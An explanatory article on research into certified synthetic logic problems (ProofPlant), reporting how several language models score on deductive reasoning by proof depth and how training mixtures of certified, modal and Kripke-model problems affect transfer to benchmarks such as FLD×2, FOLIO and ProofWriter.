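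Each problem comes with a certificate containing the proof and its mandatory steps. A checker that shares no code with the generator verifies every step and confirms that removing any mandatory step makes the hypothesis unreachable. For a neutral problem, the certificate describes small imaginary situations where the premises hold, including one where the hypothesis is true and another where it is false. In a test, all 540 certificates passed, and the checker caught every deliberate change that made a certificate invalid.

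ProofPlant met at least 99% of requests for proofs of 20 to 60 steps, taking about a third of a second or less per problem. The certificate covers only the formulas, and nothing certifies that the template-generated English is natural or accurate.

### Current models on certified problems

Juran and colleagues tested three models on 600 certified problems with up to 20 mandatory steps. The problems are about properties, as in "all A are B", with no relations between individuals. These are the percentages of entailments and contradictions that the models labelled correctly:

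| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |

DeepSeek's perfect score shows that the problems are solvable as written and that at least one current model can handle 13 or more mandatory steps. gpt-oss-120b scored well below chance for three labels because it kept answering "neutral". In every error the researchers traced by hand, the model had reported a premise as missing when it was in the text. Prompt length doesn't fully explain the decline, since accuracy on problems with fewer than 15 premises still fell from 58% with up to seven mandatory steps to 17% with 13 or more.

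*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* also reports that models more often called provable statements unprovable as proofs got deeper, sometimes claiming that facts were missing when they weren't. When the researchers separated the effects of depth and prompt length, each lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

Too much caution can't be the only problem, though. ScaleLogic problems require choosing which of four conclusions follows, with no "neutral" option, yet Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored close to chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20.

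Wording also affects results on FLD×2. The corpus often states general rules with "some" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed", and models tended to read such sentences as statements about a single case. gpt-oss-120b labelled 44% of problems correctly when the stated proof used a general rule and 77% when it didn't. Juran and colleagues then changed only the quantifier in 161 problems, for example from "something" to "everything". Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These gains are close to the margin of error, but they point to a weakness of templates, which can repeat one misleading phrase throughout a corpus.

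### Training on certified depth

In most of their training experiments, Juran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base on 3,000 problems to predict the label without writing a proof. Their main measure uses only entailments and contradictions and compares the probabilities the model assigns to those two labels. A model can't improve this score by answering "neutral" more or less often.

Their early comparisons were misleading. In one, the deep and shallow training sets shared the same neutral problems, so a problem's depth helped reveal whether it was neutral. On problems with 13 or more steps, deep training scored 78% and shallow training 45%, but the result reversed once each set had neutral problems of matching depth.

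To isolate the effect of certified depth, the researchers sorted problems with planted depths of 5 to 9 into two sets. Both sets had an average planted depth of 5.8, but the average certified depth was 2.5 in one and 5.8 in the other. Training on the set with greater certified depth at first seemed to raise scores by 11 points on QMLTP, a library of prover problems put into English, and by 3 points on FLD×2.

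Most of this came from another negation cue. Deep proofs more often ended by refuting a negated hypothesis, so "not" was a better guide to the label in the deep set. After the researchers balanced negation in both sets and retrained with 14 random seeds, no test showed a clear difference. The estimated gain was 1 point for FLD×2 (range −1 to 3) and 5 points for QMLTP (range about 0 to 10), so a moderate benefit for QMLTP remains possible. Training on problems with several proofs instead of one also changed little.

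This doesn't mean that depth is irrelevant, because both sets had equally long planted proofs. A separate experiment varied the number of mandatory steps itself. These are the results on FLD×2's entailments and contradictions, where "neutral" always counts as wrong:

| Mandatory steps in training problems | Accuracy | Answered "neutral" | Accuracy of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 only | 62% | 2% | 64% |
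| Equal parts 1–3, 4–7 and 8 or more | 60% | 6% | 64% |
| 8 or more only | 32% | 53% | 68% |

The model trained only on deep problems was just as good at telling entailment from contradiction, but it wrongly answered "neutral" about half the time. Deep-only training averaged 39% over five seeds, and results varied considerably between runs. Two smaller models, SmolLM2-360M and Gemma-3-270M, also did worse without short proofs. Including easier problems also helped in ScaleLogic, though the benefit there was faster learning.

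Shallow problems were better training data partly because they contained more distractors, since all the training sets had similar numbers of premises. Shallow-only training scored 62% with distractors and 54% without them.

### A habit learned from complete descriptions

Juran and colleagues also added problems in modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". Some of these describe a Kripke model, a set of imaginary worlds with arrows from each world to the worlds that are possible from it. "Necessarily A" is true in a world if A is true in every world its arrows lead to. The task is to decide whether a statement is true in a particular world.

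At first, each description listed every fact, so anything it left out was false. The language model learned this closed-world assumption and applied it to ordinary text. On FOLIO, the share of neutral problems it labeled contradictions rose from 25% to 33%, and the share it correctly labeled neutral fell from 24% to 12%.

To fix this, the researchers hid each fact with a probability of 30%. This left some questions without a definite answer, and they relabelled those "neutral". In larger training sets of 9,000 problems, adding these incomplete descriptions brought the share of correct neutral answers to 32%, compared with 14% without them. The researchers designed the fix after seeing the failure on the tests, but confirmed it with new random seeds.

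The repaired mixture also taught the model to identify which assumption applied. In about four in five pairs of problems that differed only in the sentence saying whether the description was complete, the model changed its answer if the correct answer changed and kept it otherwise.

With every mixture, the models also often answered "entailment" even when the researchers had removed a mandatory premise. Clark and colleagues had seen the same weakness in RuleTaker's classifier. Each test group contained an entailment, a version missing a mandatory premise, and a version with the hypothesis negated. None of the models got more than about a third of the groups fully right.

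### Mixtures against ordinary derivations

The largest comparison used nine types of certified problem: ordinary and modal deductions at three depths each, complete Kripke models at two levels of complexity, and incomplete Kripke models. The baseline imitated FLD×2's method with the same logics, solver and templates. Half its problems were ordinary deductions and half were modal, with no Kripke models and no selection by certified depth. Every training set had 3,000 problems.

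The table gives the certified mixture's lead in percentage points, calculated from rounded scores. A negative number means that the FLD×2-style data did better:

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| FOLIO | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ProverQA | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ModalBench (modal reasoning) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| TPTP (prover problems in English) | 1 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
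| QMLTP (modal prover problems in English) | 16 | −4 | 10 | 2 |
| Pairs with and without a closed world | 8 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| ProofWriter | −8 | −1 | −12 | −4 |

The certified mixture scored highest on most tests at every model size, but at 8B it led by only one to three points on five of them. Its largest lead at 8B was on the closed-world pairs, which are Kripke problems, a type that only the certified mixture contained. The trend with size is also hard to interpret because the researchers updated all the weights of the smallest model but trained only a small add-on for the others.

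The negation cue explains most of the loss on ProofWriter. On the 22 test problems where the cue gives the wrong answer, the certified mixture led by 17 points at 0.6B and 10 at 8B, though it trailed slightly at 1.7B. Balancing negation in the FLD×2-style training data barely changed the ProofWriter score of the model trained on it, so the imbalance in that data wasn't what made the model follow the cue. TPTP has a similar problem, since going by "not" alone scores 86.4% on its entailments and contradictions, higher than any 0.6B model in the comparison.

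The mixture's lead came mainly from its composition. When Juran and colleagues kept the proportions but replaced the certified deductions with ordinary generated ones, no test score changed significantly. Sorting ordinary problems by planted depth worked about as well as using certified types when all nine types had equal weight. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by adding new kinds of problems, without certifying any proofs.

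Certificates were more useful for choosing the proportions. The researchers trained 60 models on random mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture. The predicted mixture gave almost no weight to ordinary deductions with eight or more mandatory steps but 12% to modal problems of that depth. A model trained with the same weights but with problems sorted by planted depth did worse on ModalBench in every run and slightly worse on FLD×2. At larger sizes, though, the chosen proportions were mostly no better than equal ones. Using the wider Reasoning Core collection, Sileo and colleagues likewise found that narrowing the range of tasks could reduce overall transfer.

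### Another model family and written proofs

The results carried over only partly to SmolLM2-1.7B. The certified mixture beat FLD×2-style data by 20 points on TPTP and kept the share of neutral answers closer to the true share, but it was three points behind on FLD×2 and two behind on ProverQA. On ModalBench and QMLTP, the model scored near chance whichever data it trained on.

Almost all of these experiments trained models on labels alone. In a first test of proof-generation augmentation, Qwen3-0.6B learned to write proofs that cite numbered premises. A proof passed if the answer was correct and the cited premises were enough to establish it, even if the intermediate steps were wrong. On new certified problems, 63% of the proofs passed after training on certified problems, compared with 30% after training on ordinary generated ones. The gap was widest on problems with 11 to 15 mandatory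 steps, where 67% passed versus 12%.

The test problems came from the same generator as the certified training problems, which favours that training set. The advantage disappeared outside that logic. On ProverQA, 12% of the proofs passed with either kind of training, and on FLD×2 the model trained on certified problems did slightly worse, at 17% versus 20%. A larger model trained on five logics did better on shallow problems from other datasets, but so did its counterpart trained on ordinary problems.

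Juran and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where their finding that certified depth adds little may not hold. A model trained on labels never has to write out the mandatory steps, but a model that writes out its own reasoning must complete them to earn its reward reliably.
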